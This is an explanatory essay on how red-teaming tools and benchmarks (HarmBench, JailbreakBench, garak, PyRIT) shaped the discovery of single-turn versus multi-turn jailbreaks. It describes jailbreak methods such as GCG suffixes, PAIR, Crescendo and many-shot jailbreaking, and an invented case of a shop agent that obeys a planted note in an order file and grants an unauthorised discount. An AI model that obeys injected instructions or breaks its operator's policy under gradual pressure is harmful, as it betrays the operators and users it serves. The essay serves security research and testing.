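# How the design of red-teaming tools shapes which AI vulnerabilities are found

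## What does a red-teaming tool assume about an attack?

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail in the ways an adversary would. The term comes from warfare and computer security, as Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues note in *garak* (2024). With large language models, it usually means getting a model to misbehave by talking to it, either by hand or with software. A red-teaming tool sends attacks to a *target*, which is the model or application under test, and passes the replies to a *judge*, which is a rule, a classifier or another model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure. (The open-source scanner garak calls its judges detectors; PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit, calls them scorers.) The main result is usually an *attack success rate*, or ASR, which is the share of attempts, or of behaviours the attacks try to elicit, for which the judge reports success.

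Anyone who writes a red-teaming tool has to define an attack in code. In many early automated tests, an attack was one prompt followed by one response. Did that definition delay the discovery of attacks that unfold over several messages, work through tools such as email, or depend on something the system has stored?

A *jailbreak* is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Two examples from 2024 are Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking. Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), opens with an innocuous question and escalates in small steps that build on the model's own replies. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the model's context with many examples of harmful exchanges, often more than a hundred, before the real request. Russinovich and colleagues remarked that every benchmark at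 the time covered only single-turn jailbreaks. This is a reason to suspect that the gap in the benchmarks kept Crescendo from being published sooner, but there may be other explanations.

### Three interfaces

Suppose a shop's chatbot is instructed never to grant a discount but has two weaknesses. It grants one when a customer asks three friendly questions in turn: whether the shop values loyal buyers, what a fair gesture for a late parcel would be, and whether they can have that gesture on today's order. It also grants one when it reads a planted note in an order file claiming that a manager has already approved ten percent off. Whether a red-teaming tool can catch either weakness depends on its *abstraction*, the simplified form in which it represents targets, attacks and results, because this determines what the tool can record and repeat.

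**Prompt and response.** The simplest abstraction treats the target as a function from a prompt to a response. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write the attacker's task as a search problem:

`find P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R ~ q_T(P)`

`P` is the prompt and `T` the target. `q_T(P)` is the probability distribution over the responses that `T` might give to `P`, and the sign `~` means that `R` is one response drawn from it. `JUDGE` returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for comparing automated attacks, turn the same picture into a score:

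`ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)`

Here `y` is the behaviour the tester wants to elicit, and `g` is the attack method, which produces `N` test cases, `x_1` to `x_N`. The target model is `f`, and `f_T(x_i)` is its completion of test case `x_i`, where `T` is now the number of tokens (word fragments) it generates. The classifier `c` returns 1 if the completion shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over all the test cases. In a *single-turn test* like this one, the target receives one prompt, with no earlier conversation, and the judge scores its one response.

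When a tester runs the shop assistant through this interface, the tool sends a request for a discount, the assistant declines, and the log shows one prompt, one refusal and a score of 0. Sending only the customer's third question also fails, because without the earlier talk of late parcels there is no gesture to apply, and the assistant asks what the customer means. A tester could paste a written-out version of the first two exchanges into the prompt, but would have to think of doing so and invent the assistant's side, because the interface has nowhere to put the assistant's real replies.

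**Conversation.** A *turn* is one message to the target together with its reply. For attacks that take several, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write

`r_t = M(q_t | H_(t-1))`

where `M` is the target model, `t` numbers the turns, `q_t` is the attacker's message at turn `t` and `r_t` is the reply. The vertical bar means "given". `H_(t-1)` is the history that the target can see, made up of all the earlier pairs from `(q_1, r_1)` to `(q_(t-1), r_(t-1))`. After each reply the new pair joins the history, which becomes `H_t`. At the first turn the history is empty and the formula collapses into the prompt-and-response case, so a single-turn test is a conversation that somebody stopped after one exchange. A *multi-turn attack* is an attack spread over several turns of one conversation that the target can see.

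With this interface, the tool can log the three friendly questions and their answers in order and run them again later, but the judge may not receive the whole exchange. Zhang and colleagues allow for a judge that receives only the latest reply, `E(r_t, x)`, and for one that receives the whole history, `E(H_t, x)`, where `x` is the harmful behaviour. If the assistant's last reply is "Of course, all done!", a judge that receives only that reply cannot tell that anyone has received a discount.

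Even the full transcript leaves out the shop's records, so it doesn't show whether the assistant announced a discount without entering it or entered one without mentioning it. The planted note is missing altogether, because the attacker's only move in this notation is to send `q_t`, and the note reaches the assistant another way.

**Agent and environment.** An *agent* is a model that acts in several steps by calling tools such as a browser, email or code execution. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, test customer-service agents, one of which works for an online shop, and describe each tool call as a change to a database:

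`T_db: (s_db, a_db) → (s'_db, o_db)`

`T_db` is the rule that carries out the call. `s_db` is the state of the database (its contents) before the call, and `a_db` is the action, such as looking up an order or changing a price. `s'_db` is the state after the call, and `o_db` is the observation, the text that the call returns to the agent. The customer cannot see what passes between the agent and the database.

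An honest customer asks where a parcel is. The agent looks up the order, and the observation contains the note. The agent calls the discount tool, the price in the database drops, and the customer hears that the parcel will arrive on Tuesday. Nothing in the conversation looks wrong. This attack is a *prompt injection*, in which somebody places instructions in the text a model reads so that the model follows them instead of its user or developer. It is *indirect* when the instructions arrive through a document, web page or tool result. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test environment. It marks places in the stored data where an attacker can put text, gives the agent an ordinary task, and then runs code that checks the state for signs that the attacker got what they wanted. The judge is code rather than a model because an injection strong enough to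 hijack the agent might hijack a model judge too.

Even an environment with state can miss attacks, depending on what the designer lets the attacker control. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) defines a setting in which an episode runs from a starting state `s_0` to a final state `s_J`, and the attack succeeds if a check `G_adv(s_J)` holds at the end. The attacker controls only tool outputs, with text fixed in advance, and the user's request is honest, so the setting covers the planted note but not the three friendly questions.

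*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) treats the customer as the attacker instead. It reworks τ-bench so that simulated customers try to talk an agent out of its cancellation and refund rules, for example by falsely claiming to have bought insurance. An attack counts as successful only if the agent performs the forbidden action. On the airline tasks, an attacker that had studied the policy succeeded in 70.0% of trials against GPT-4o, while a simulated customer who asked for the same things without any strategy succeeded in 42.5%. Both could talk for up to 30 turns, so the turn limit does not explain the difference. A tool that supports long conversations can still understate the risk if its simulated attacker is naive.

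Checks on the final state can also miss failures. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database in the correct state.

### Three kinds of memory

Tool documentation and research papers often use "multi-turn" loosely, usually because they don't distinguish between what the attacker remembers from earlier attempts, what the target can see of the earlier conversation, and what has changed in the environment. In the shop, these are recorded in the customer's private list of failed pleas, the chat transcript, and the order file.

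In PAIR, the method of Chao and colleagues, the attacker has a record of earlier attempts but the target does not. A second model writes the attacks, logs its failed prompts with their replies and scores, and uses the log to write a better prompt. The target answers each prompt "without context or history". The standard setup runs thirty parallel streams of up to three attempts each, so the target can receive as many as ninety prompts, each as the start of a new conversation. PAIR is therefore an *adaptive attack* but not a multi-turn one. An attack is adaptive if its next step depends on the target's earlier replies, even if the target keeps no record of them. Sources do not apply this distinction consistently. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) correctly observe in *Building Safe GenAI Applications* that such "iterative" methods only track earlier attempts, but still classify them as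 multi-turn attacks. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing agents, also lists PAIR as a multi-turn method, though the same page explains how the toolkit resets the target before each new attempt.

The target's memory, `H_(t-1)`, can be a text that someone else supplies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so the software that calls the model resends the whole conversation every time and can include replies the model never gave. Other applications store the conversation on their own servers. Promptfoo's *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy* documents an automated attacker, part of a widely available testing tool, that has a mode for each case. One mode resends the full transcript at every turn, and the other sends only the newest message and relies on the application to have kept the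 rest. Hydra separately keeps the attacker's own memory for the length of a scan, so it can reuse a tactic that worked in an earlier test.

Environment state differs from both because leaving it out of the next message doesn't remove it. When a target refuses, the Crescendo routine in Strands Agents deletes the last exchange and tries another angle from the point before it. It never deletes a turn in which the agent called a tool. Deleting that turn would not reverse the tool's effects, such as a refund. State can also outlast the conversation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists attacks that write to an agent's persistent memory, which require access to that memory but keep their effect across sessions. In the shop example, closing the chat window removes the first two friendly questions, but the note stays in the order file, where an agent can later open it.

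A *stateful attack* depends on something the system keeps between steps, such as conversation history, memory, files or a database. The friendly questions and the note are both stateful. The questions are also multi-turn, while the note needs only one message, from a customer who means no harm.

### How a tool can influence what people find

An attack is *expressible* in a tool if the tool can run it once someone knows about it. It is *discoverable* if using the tool would plausibly reveal it. The difference matters because attacks are easy to express. In garak, a target is any object that produces text from some input, and adding a new attack takes a short piece of Python, so a determined user can express many attacks. But Derczynski and colleagues describe users adding attacks "as new attacks are discovered", and attacks added this way are discovered outside garak.

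*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an infrastructure scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that identifies server software with rules written as single requests. For one program, MLflow, the scanner must fetch a page, find the address of a script in it, fetch the script and read the version number there. The rule format cannot express that sequence, so the developers added a way to write such checks as ordinary code. Most tools have a similar way around their limits, which helps people who already know what they want to send.

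Expression is therefore only one of four ways a tool can influence discovery, and perhaps the least important. Defaults are another. Palo Alto Networks' *Multi-Turn Conversations*, the manual page for a commercial red-teaming product, states that multi-turn attacks are off until the user switches them on for a given target. A customer who never changes that setting will not run one, even though the product can express them.

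Cost can also push testers toward single prompts. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* rates its fixed single-prompt attacks as low cost and all of its ready-made multi-turn attacks as high cost. Several adaptive single-turn methods are also rated high, so part of the expense comes from running an attacker model at all. The instructions for the attack-writing agent in *AutoRISE* (2026) describe multi-turn attacks as powerful but advise keeping them to about 5 to 10 percent of the mix, because the calls have to run one after another. These recent documents show that cost and defaults can favor single prompts, but not how strong that effect was in 2023.

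The last way a tool can miss a flaw is through its judge. Yang and colleagues argue that a test is valid only if it can produce the kind of evidence needed to show the flaw, and that repeating the test does not make up for the wrong kind of evidence. For example, a keyword judge that searches the shop assistant's replies for "discount" will miss a discount described as a "gesture", and the report will record a successful attack as a success for the defence. The choice of judge affects more than a few borderline cases. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same attack outputs with different judges, the measured success rates changed substantially.

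Discoverability is harder to establish than expressibility, because it depends on how a tool searches and who is using it. A tool that replays fixed scripts can ask the three friendly questions only if someone has already written them. A tool with an attacker model that reads each reply before choosing the next message might find them by chance. To find the planted note, a tool has to try adding text to the order file and then check the price. A person using a chat window doesn't have these limits and could always ask a second question. The design of the tools can therefore have delayed a discovery only if the people who might have made it were searching with the tools or taking their idea of an attack from them.

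## Why did automated tests settle on one prompt and one response?

Researchers who built automated tests for chat models in 2023 and 2024 based much of their idea of an attack on work with systems that do not hold conversations. RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020) gives a language model the opening of a sentence and scores the continuation for toxicity. Because a model that only continues text has no conversational turns, one prompt and one completion make a complete test.

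The other ancestor is the *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The classic case is a photograph with faint noise added that makes an image classifier name the wrong object. A classifier takes one input and returns one label, and researchers kept that arrangement when they moved from pictures to text. They might swap a few words in a positive film review for synonyms until a classifier labeled it negative. The swaps had to preserve the review's meaning, because a classifier's errors on gibberish aren't interesting.

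In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG, an automatic method for generating jailbreaks, and asked why nobody had managed this before when it added so little to existing techniques. They offered two explanations, neither of which they tested. They suspected that researchers had kept an idea of attacks from work on text classifiers, where nonsense text proves nothing, and so had not looked for nonsense that breaks a chat model. They also suggested that models had only recently become capable enough for anyone to want to extract harmful behaviour from them.

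In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues listed how automated red teaming differs from the older work. The attacker writes a new input instead of altering an existing one, no longer has to preserve the original meaning or stay within a size limit, and usually faces a model that generates text. The list does not include the number of inputs. Researchers still allowed the attacker only one prompt, although they had dropped nearly every restriction on what it could contain.

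### An attack as a string

GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, leaves the harmful request as it stands and appends a suffix, a run of extra tokens that often looks like nonsense. A program chooses the suffix by minimising a loss:

`L(x_1:n) = −log p(x*_(n+1:n+H) | x_1:n)`

`x_1:n` is the whole input of `n` tokens, which consists of the request, the suffix and the fixed text that chat software wraps around them. `x*_(n+1:n+H)` is the opening of `H` tokens that the attacker wants in the reply, normally an agreement that repeats the request. For the shop assistant, it might be "Sure, here is your discount". `p` is the probability that the model gives to this opening after reading the input, so a low loss means that the reply is likely to start this way. The attacker hopes that a model that starts by agreeing will go on to comply.

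The program can change only the suffix. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate how each possible token replacement would change the loss, and shortlists replacements on that basis. It then tries a random batch of single replacements from the shortlist and keeps the best one. Zou and colleagues ran this for 500 steps.

Under this objective, an attack is by definition a single string. In the shop example, the first friendly question asks whether the assistant values loyal buyers. The assistant's "yes" doesn't help the attacker until two turns later, in a reply that the assistant has not yet written, but the loss covers only the opening of the next reply. An attacker could paste a finished conversation into `x_1:n` and optimise the last message, but that freezes the assistant's earlier answers. A live assistant might answer a changed first question differently, and a gradient computed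 on the frozen text does not account for that.

The same paper introduced AdvBench, a benchmark with 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Mazeika and colleagues later counted only 58 distinct behaviours among the 500. For the behaviours, the attacker's stated goal is to find "a single attack string" that makes the model attempt as many of them as possible. In a test on 100 of the strings, GCG made the open model Vicuna-7B produce 88% of them, against 25% for the best earlier method. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on commercial ones. At least one suffix succeeded for 86.6% of behaviours on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, though for only 2.1% on Claude 2.

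"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models", the July 2023 paper behind the best-known single-string attack, also describes a two-message attack on Claude 2, a resistant model. Before sending the request with its suffix, the researchers drew the model into a simple word game that set up substitutes for key terms. This worked in some cases, and they suggested automating it with an attack "split up over two prompts". They reported the manual version as an anecdote, without a success rate.

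PAIR, which followed in October 2023, came closer to a conversation. Chao and colleagues took inspiration from social engineering and describe a "back-and-forth conversational interaction" between the attacking model and the target, although only the attacker has access to the earlier exchanges.

Chao and colleagues limited the attacker to three rounds of refinement per stream. They had tried up to twelve, but most successes came on the first or second attempt, and further rounds added less and less. Past fifty rounds, the attacker tended to get stuck repeating itself. The target retained nothing between rounds, so these experiments measured the value of retrying and can't show whether long exchanges that build on earlier answers are worthwhile. The July 2024 revision of the paper lists multi-turn conversations as future work.

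### What the benchmarks standardised

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench because nobody could compare the attacks that were piling up. They found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers, with little overlap in the methods that those papers compared. Their remedy was a fixed pipeline:

1. **Behaviour to test cases.** An attack method receives a description of a behaviour and produces a list of test cases. Some methods paste the description into a template that people have already used successfully. Others, including PAIR, query the target while they work.
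2. **Test case to completion.** The target receives each test case and writes 512 tokens, picking the most probable token every time so that the same input gives the same output.
3. **Completion to verdict.** For most behaviours the classifier is a version of the Llama 2 model that the authors trained for the job. For copyrighted text, a program checks whether the completion closely matches the original.

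Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 methods from 12 papers, among them GCG, PAIR and the plain unaltered request, against 33 models and defences.

A hundred of HarmBench's behaviours come with a context, such as a profile of an invented person, and a request that refers to it. These are the closest HarmBench gets to a conversation, but the tester still supplies everything in one input. HarmBench does not mention conversations when it defines the task or describes the kinds of attacker it supports. The paper sorts attackers by their access to the model: none, the ability to send queries, or possession of the model's weights.

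*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) aims mainly to make results reproducible. It stores successful prompts so that anyone can download and resend them. The paper says it accepts "any jailbreaking attack", but the software takes submissions as a list with one string for each behaviour, and each stored record has one field for the prompt and one for the response. Nobody could enter the three friendly questions as three messages. The paper states that attackers may not change the developer's instructions to the model, write the beginning of its reply, or use anything except text, but it doesn't list the restriction to one message.

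| | AdvBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 500 strings, 500 behaviours | 510 behaviours | 100 behaviours, plus 100 harmless ones on the same topics |
| What the target receives | one string | one test case at a time | one string |
| Length of reply | not standardised | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
| Judge | exact match for strings; a reasonable attempt for behaviours | trained classifier; text matching for copyright | Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt |
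| Attacks in the first comparison | 4 | 18 | 4 |

These designs are alike because overlapping groups of researchers made them. Andy Zou and Zifan Wang worked on both GCG and HarmBench, and all six of PAIR's authors also worked on JailbreakBench, which defines a jailbreak with nearly the same formula. The benchmarks also share material. JailbreakBench takes 18% of its behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. Mazeika and colleagues tabulated ten earlier papers, four of which had tested on AdvBench or a subset of it. A few groups therefore set the format in which others reported their attacks, and an attack in another format could not be listed on their leaderboards.

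### The dialogue test of 2022

Some earlier automated tests went beyond one exchange. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to find failures in another, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. Most of their experiments were single-turn. In the largest, the attacking model wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. They then had the two models hold conversations longer than one exchange.

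The attacking model wrote first, and then it and the chatbot took turns, each reading the whole exchange before replying and writing up to eight messages. Four methods were used to generate 4,000 dialogues each. In the first, the attacking model had instructions to provoke the chatbot subtly. The second used the same instructions but opened with a question from the single-turn experiments, and the third also supplied examples of dialogues in which people had got a chatbot to behave badly. The fourth was a control in which neither side was trying to cause trouble. A classifier used the dialogue history to mark each of the chatbot's replies as offensive or not.

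With all three adversarial methods, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. Perez and colleagues concluded that some harmful behaviour does not appear in the first turn and "require[s] multi-turn red teaming to find". They also found that the next message was more likely to be offensive when more of the preceding ones were, and recommended ending such conversations early. This second result is harder to interpret, because a conversation with seven offensive messages in a row is probably about a topic that invites offence, and the topic may explain part of the pattern.

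The experiment was much more limited than Crescendo. The chatbot's politeness came from a written introduction, and the attacker sought offensive replies in general rather than a particular forbidden task. But the experiment had nearly everything a multi-turn test needs: an automated attacker that adapts, a target that retains earlier turns, and a judge that takes the conversation history into account. Perez and colleagues even described dialogue testing as a generalisation of single-turn testing, so the idea was available in February 2022 to anyone who read their paper to the end.

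Mazeika and colleagues cite this paper as one of two models for HarmBench's definition of red teaming, and they took two of their 18 attack methods from it. They included its single-turn methods in the benchmark but not the conversational version. Their appendix summary of the paper's evaluation lists offensive text, leaked training data, contact details and bias, but not the dialogues. They may have counted the dialogues under offensive text, which the dialogues were used to measure.

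### What one turn made easier

Mazeika and colleagues argue at length for a wide range of behaviours, comparable results and robust scoring. Neither they nor Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues argue for limiting tests to a single turn, so their reasons for that choice have to be inferred from the problems they were trying to solve.

The most pressing reason was comparability. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the target's reply, which earlier papers had not standardised, could by itself change the measured success rate by up to 30%. Conversations add more settings to standardise, such as how many turns the attacker gets, whether it may take back a message the target refused, and what counts as one attempt. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, still define the attack success rate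 as the proportion of inputs that produce a jailbroken response. By that definition, the three friendly questions score one out of three even though the customer gets the discount, whereas a tester who counts conversations would record one success out of one.

Automated tests also settled on single prompts because they are easier to repeat. A tester can save a prompt and send it to next year's model. Russinovich and colleagues explain that a conversation is harder to reuse because each message depends on the particular model's earlier replies. If the shop assistant answers the question about loyal buyers by offering a free mug, a scripted question about late parcels may no longer help the attack. Instead of a fixed set of conversations, they propose distributing an automated attacker that can respond to the target's replies.

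This is an obstacle for a fixed dataset, but less of one for a benchmark like HarmBench, which already ran adaptive attackers afresh against each target. An automated attacker does make the measurement less clean, because the score depends on the attacker as well as the target. When Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against the same Vicuna model with different attackers, the success rate was 88% with Mixtral, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5. PAIR has this problem even though it doesn't hold a conversation with the target, and both benchmarks include PAIR anyway.

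Cost only partly explains why automated tests settled on one prompt and one response. In the JailbreakBench comparison, GCG used about 256,000 queries for each behaviour and PAIR an average of 34 on Vicuna. A ten-message conversation would take fewer queries than either. Single prompts do save money when testing many models, because a tester can generate a prompt once and try it on dozens of them, whereas a live conversation needs an attacker model running against every target. To limit costs, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the paid models that some attacks relied on with the open model Mixtral. They also left out two of Perez and colleagues' methods because each would have required training a new attacker for every behaviour.

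Judging even a single reply was also difficult. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues tested six judges on 300 prompts and responses, using the majority vote of three experts as the reference label for the jailbreak attempts. The best judge matched the reference labels 90.7% of the time, and a judge that searched for a simple list of phrases matched them 56.0% of the time. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. Researchers had only just found a usable judge for single replies, so they had good reason not to start on whole transcripts. Leaving out the dialogue history makes a judge simpler to build, but Perez and colleagues had found that classifiers that ignored it did poorly even at spotting offensive replies.

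Purpura and colleagues add that single-turn tests are "simple to implement" and suit applications that have no memory. A text classifier or a tool that summarises one document at a time fits that description, but people used ChatGPT, Claude and Vicuna, which were among the main targets in 2023, by talking to them. The practical reasons explain why a benchmark would start with one turn, but not why its authors would leave conversations off a list of known limitations, which seems more likely to be due to habit.

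### How far the single turn still dominates

Russinovich and colleagues' claim that "all current benchmarks focus solely on single-turn jailbreaks" fits AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, but it is too strong as a statement about all benchmarks. Their own survey of related work mentions a dataset of two-turn jailbreaks. Perez and colleagues took their example dialogues from a 2021 collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, although that collection concerns offensive language and not jailbreaks. *MultiBreak* (2026), itself a multi-turn benchmark, cites four earlier ones, three of them from 2024, though some of these may have appeared after Russinovich and colleagues first made the claim. It would be safer to say that researchers usually compared their attacks on single-turn benchmarks. Russinovich and colleagues themselves measured Crescendo on a subset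 of AdvBench, which they could do because a list of forbidden behaviours does not limit how many messages an attacker may send.

Similar claims kept appearing after multi-turn attacks had become well known. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, August 2025) said that current work "only focuses on single-turn jailbreaking", more than a year after Crescendo. Part of the disagreement is over terminology, because the paper is about what happens after a jailbreak has succeeded, when the user asks follow-up questions or changes the subject, and fewer people had studied that. Authors introducing a new benchmark also have a motive to understate earlier work, so statements like these are poor evidence of how much multi-turn work exists.

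*MultiBreak* cites nine single-turn benchmarks and four multi-turn ones, but those citations were chosen to illustrate an argument, so the ratio is only a rough guide and a full count would be better. Srivastava and colleagues describe a broader shift from static prompts to "dynamic, multi-step interactions", but still name HarmBench among the five benchmarks they found in use for red teaming. Research on attack methods appears to have moved faster than benchmarks have. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark cites at least two systems that generate multi-turn attacks automatically and two defences against such attacks.

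The older format also persists in some newer tests. According to *MultiBreak*, existing multi-turn benchmarks are either small extensions of single-turn datasets or synthetic collections with limited coverage. The first kind takes a request written to stand alone and spreads it over several messages. It can show whether the extra turns make that request more likely to succeed, but it is less likely to include a harm that only makes sense in the middle of a conversation.

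## How do the open-source tools represent an attack?

HarmBench and JailbreakBench measure existing attacks. Testers looking for weaknesses in their own product can use an open-source framework, a set of reusable parts for sending attacks to a system and scoring the replies. These frameworks are a good place to check whether the single-turn habit delayed discoveries, because some of their designers set out to find new problems. Derczynski and colleagues built garak for "exploration and discovery" and thought treating its results as a benchmark would be pointless.

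Two of the most widely used frameworks, garak and PyRIT, represent attacks differently. garak groups its results by prompt, while PyRIT groups them by conversation.

### garak

Derczynski and colleagues took their model from Nmap, a network scanner from 1997 that finds the machines and services on a network by sending packets and analysing what comes back. garak does the same with prompts and replies, using four kinds of component:

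- A generator stands for the target, for example a commercial model, a Python function or a chatbot with no language model inside.
- A probe tries to bring out one kind of failure and may send thousands of prompts in a run.
- A detector scores the replies, either by searching for certain words or with a trained classifier.
- A buff alters what a probe is about to send, for example by paraphrasing it, putting it in lower case, or translating it into another language and back. The idea resembles fuzzing, in which testers feed a program large numbers of distorted inputs to see what breaks.

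A harness connects the components and produces a log with one line for each prompt. In a sample garak run, GPT-3.5 wrongly answered that 7253 is not a prime number. The failure took one exchange, so the log entry is a complete record of it. The entry holds the question, the answer, the names of the probe and the detector, and a score of 1.

Much of the catalogue came from published research. The launch list of probes includes GCG, PAIR, PAIR's tree-searching successor TAP, 666 jailbreak prompts written by internet users, and the most provocative sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Attack code from research papers usually needed a lot of modification to work on another system, and Derczynski and colleagues wanted non-experts to be able to run it. The list doesn't include Crescendo or many-shot jailbreaking, although garak's design allowed for many-shot jailbreaking because the whole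 attack fits in one prompt.

Derczynski and colleagues picture a grid with attack strategies on one axis and possible vulnerabilities on the other, and garak shows where on the grid a model tends to fail. This can reveal surprises, such as an old trick that works on a new model. GCG and a similar method, AutoDAN, can also generate new attack strings, but a new strategy has to come from elsewhere before anyone can add it to the grid. According to interviews that Derczynski and colleagues cite, red teamers learned their practices mainly from online communities, especially on Twitter and Discord.

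The 2024 paper lists several limits. Nobody can know the full set of a model's vulnerabilities, detectors are fragile, the probes are only in English, and garak does not cover problems in the wider system, such as code execution or weak access controls. The paper therefore recommends using garak as part of a human assessment and alongside other security tools. Its limitations section does not mention conversations, although garak had one conversational probe.

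### The probe that holds a dialogue

That probe is called atkgen, short for attack generation. It sets a small attacking model against the target for up to five exchanges, and the published version tries to get the target to write something toxic. Derczynski and colleagues knew of the 2022 work by Perez and colleagues but judged it hard to replicate, so they looked for the simplest thing that would work:

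1. They took transcripts, published by Anthropic, of people trying to make a chatbot misbehave, and ran a toxicity classifier over the chatbot's replies.
2. From each conversation in which the classifier found a toxic reply, they cut out pairs consisting of something the chatbot had written and the person's next message. They added the person's opening message with nothing before it.
3. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to produce the second half of a pair when given the first.

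The people in those transcripts could plan several messages ahead, but cutting the transcripts into pairs discards the plan. The resulting attacker reads only the target's latest reply, a design its makers call "almost sub-MVP", meaning barely good enough to release. In the shop example, this attacker could still ask the third friendly question, because the assistant's previous reply mentions the gesture. But it could not plan to ask about loyal buyers and use the answer two messages later.

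A garak generator turns input into text, so the target has access to earlier messages only if the generator passes them along or the application stores them itself.

Derczynski and colleagues tried atkgen on seven models and got some toxic output from each. The share of toxic replies ranged from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an older open model, and was 2.9% for GPT-4. Each model took part in twenty dialogues of five exchanges, according to the table of results, though the paper's main text gives ten. If the table is right, the figure for GPT-3.5 may represent a single reply. The experiment had no single-turn comparison, and the results do not separate first replies from fifth ones. They therefore show that a weak attacker can sometimes succeed, but not whether the conversation helped.

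atkgen also learns from garak's other results. The tool keeps a file of successful attempts, and users can retrain the attacker on it. That may keep the attacker up to date, though it will mostly learn more of what garak already knows how to find.

### PyRIT

Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, in February 2024. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Releases Red Teaming Tool for Generative AI* reported that it supported two styles of attack, single-turn and multi-turn, and saved the intermediate exchanges. The release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit* confirm that the first packaged version, 0.1.0, included worked examples of multi-turn attacks.

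The company's red team developed the tool alongside its own work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the team's move from "fully manual probing" to probing with automated help. This team, at least, was talking to its targets before it had the software, so it would be surprising if the software had left conversations out.

PyRIT's early versions had five main parts. *Targets* are the systems PyRIT sends messages to, including the system under test and any model that helps with the attack. *Converters* rewrite a message before it is sent, much as garak's buffs do, and *scorers* judge the replies. *Memory* is a database of everything sent and received, in which each message belongs to a numbered conversation. An *orchestrator* runs the attack using the other four. The simplest orchestrator applies converters to a list of prompts and sends them.

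Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, trace the multi-turn version, which is a loop:

1. An attacking model receives an objective and writes a message.
2. The target replies.
3. A third model decides whether the attack has met its objective.
4. If it has not, the attacking model reads the reply and writes the next message. The loop ends when the attack succeeds or meets some other stopping rule.

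Microsoft's team tried this kind of loop on Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password with stronger defences at each level. Ecosyste.ms lists both a target and a scorer written for the game. In this trial, the attacking model had the history of its earlier attempts, but Gandalf treated each message as the first.

Like PAIR, the Gandalf trial was therefore adaptive but not multi-turn. The loop is the same whether or not the target retains earlier messages, and PyRIT's memory would show what looks like a conversation in both cases. If the shop assistant worked like Gandalf, a tester could read the three friendly questions in order in the database and conclude that the assistant resists gradual persuasion, even though it had received each question without the earlier ones.

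### How PyRIT's data model changed

Version 0.3.0 let users duplicate a stored conversation, which made PAIR, TAP and Crescendo easier to implement, according to the notes in Ecosyste.ms. After a refusal, an attacker can return to a copy of the conversation from before it and try another message. The same version included a "Crescendo-style" attack, a set of written instructions for the attacking model. Version 0.4.0 added a dedicated Crescendo orchestrator, PAIR, TAP and a first implementation of many-shot jailbreaking. Version 0.6.0 let testers start a Crescendo attack from a conversation they supply.

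PyRIT supported multi-turn conversations before it included Crescendo, a well-known conversational attack. A programmer could probably have written Crescendo in PyRIT in February 2024, but the developers found reasons to add new parts to the framework when they implemented the attack.

PyRIT 0.7.0 introduced an early command-line scanner, which runs tests from a settings file so that users don't have to program them. The scanner could send only single-turn prompts, although PyRIT had supported conversations for about a year. The next version added support for most multi-turn attacks. The benchmarks also started with single prompts, but multi-turn support came sooner for the scanner, perhaps because PyRIT already had the necessary parts.

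In version 0.10.0, the developers rewrote much of the package. Microsoft's *Releases* describes how they replaced the orchestrators with *executors*, which run attacks as separate classes with a common structure. They converted both Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking to this form. The result of an attack now also includes the attacking model's own conversations and the branches that the attack abandoned, so a tester can see what failed before the attack succeeded.

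The same version separated an *objective* from a *prompt*, which PyRIT had previously stored as one type of object. An objective is what the attacker wants, and many different prompts might achieve it. The distinction matters for scoring because a judge that has the objective can at least try to determine whether the "gesture" the shop's customer requested was a discount. The release candidate for this version added a scorer that reads the entire conversation, which would show whether it was.

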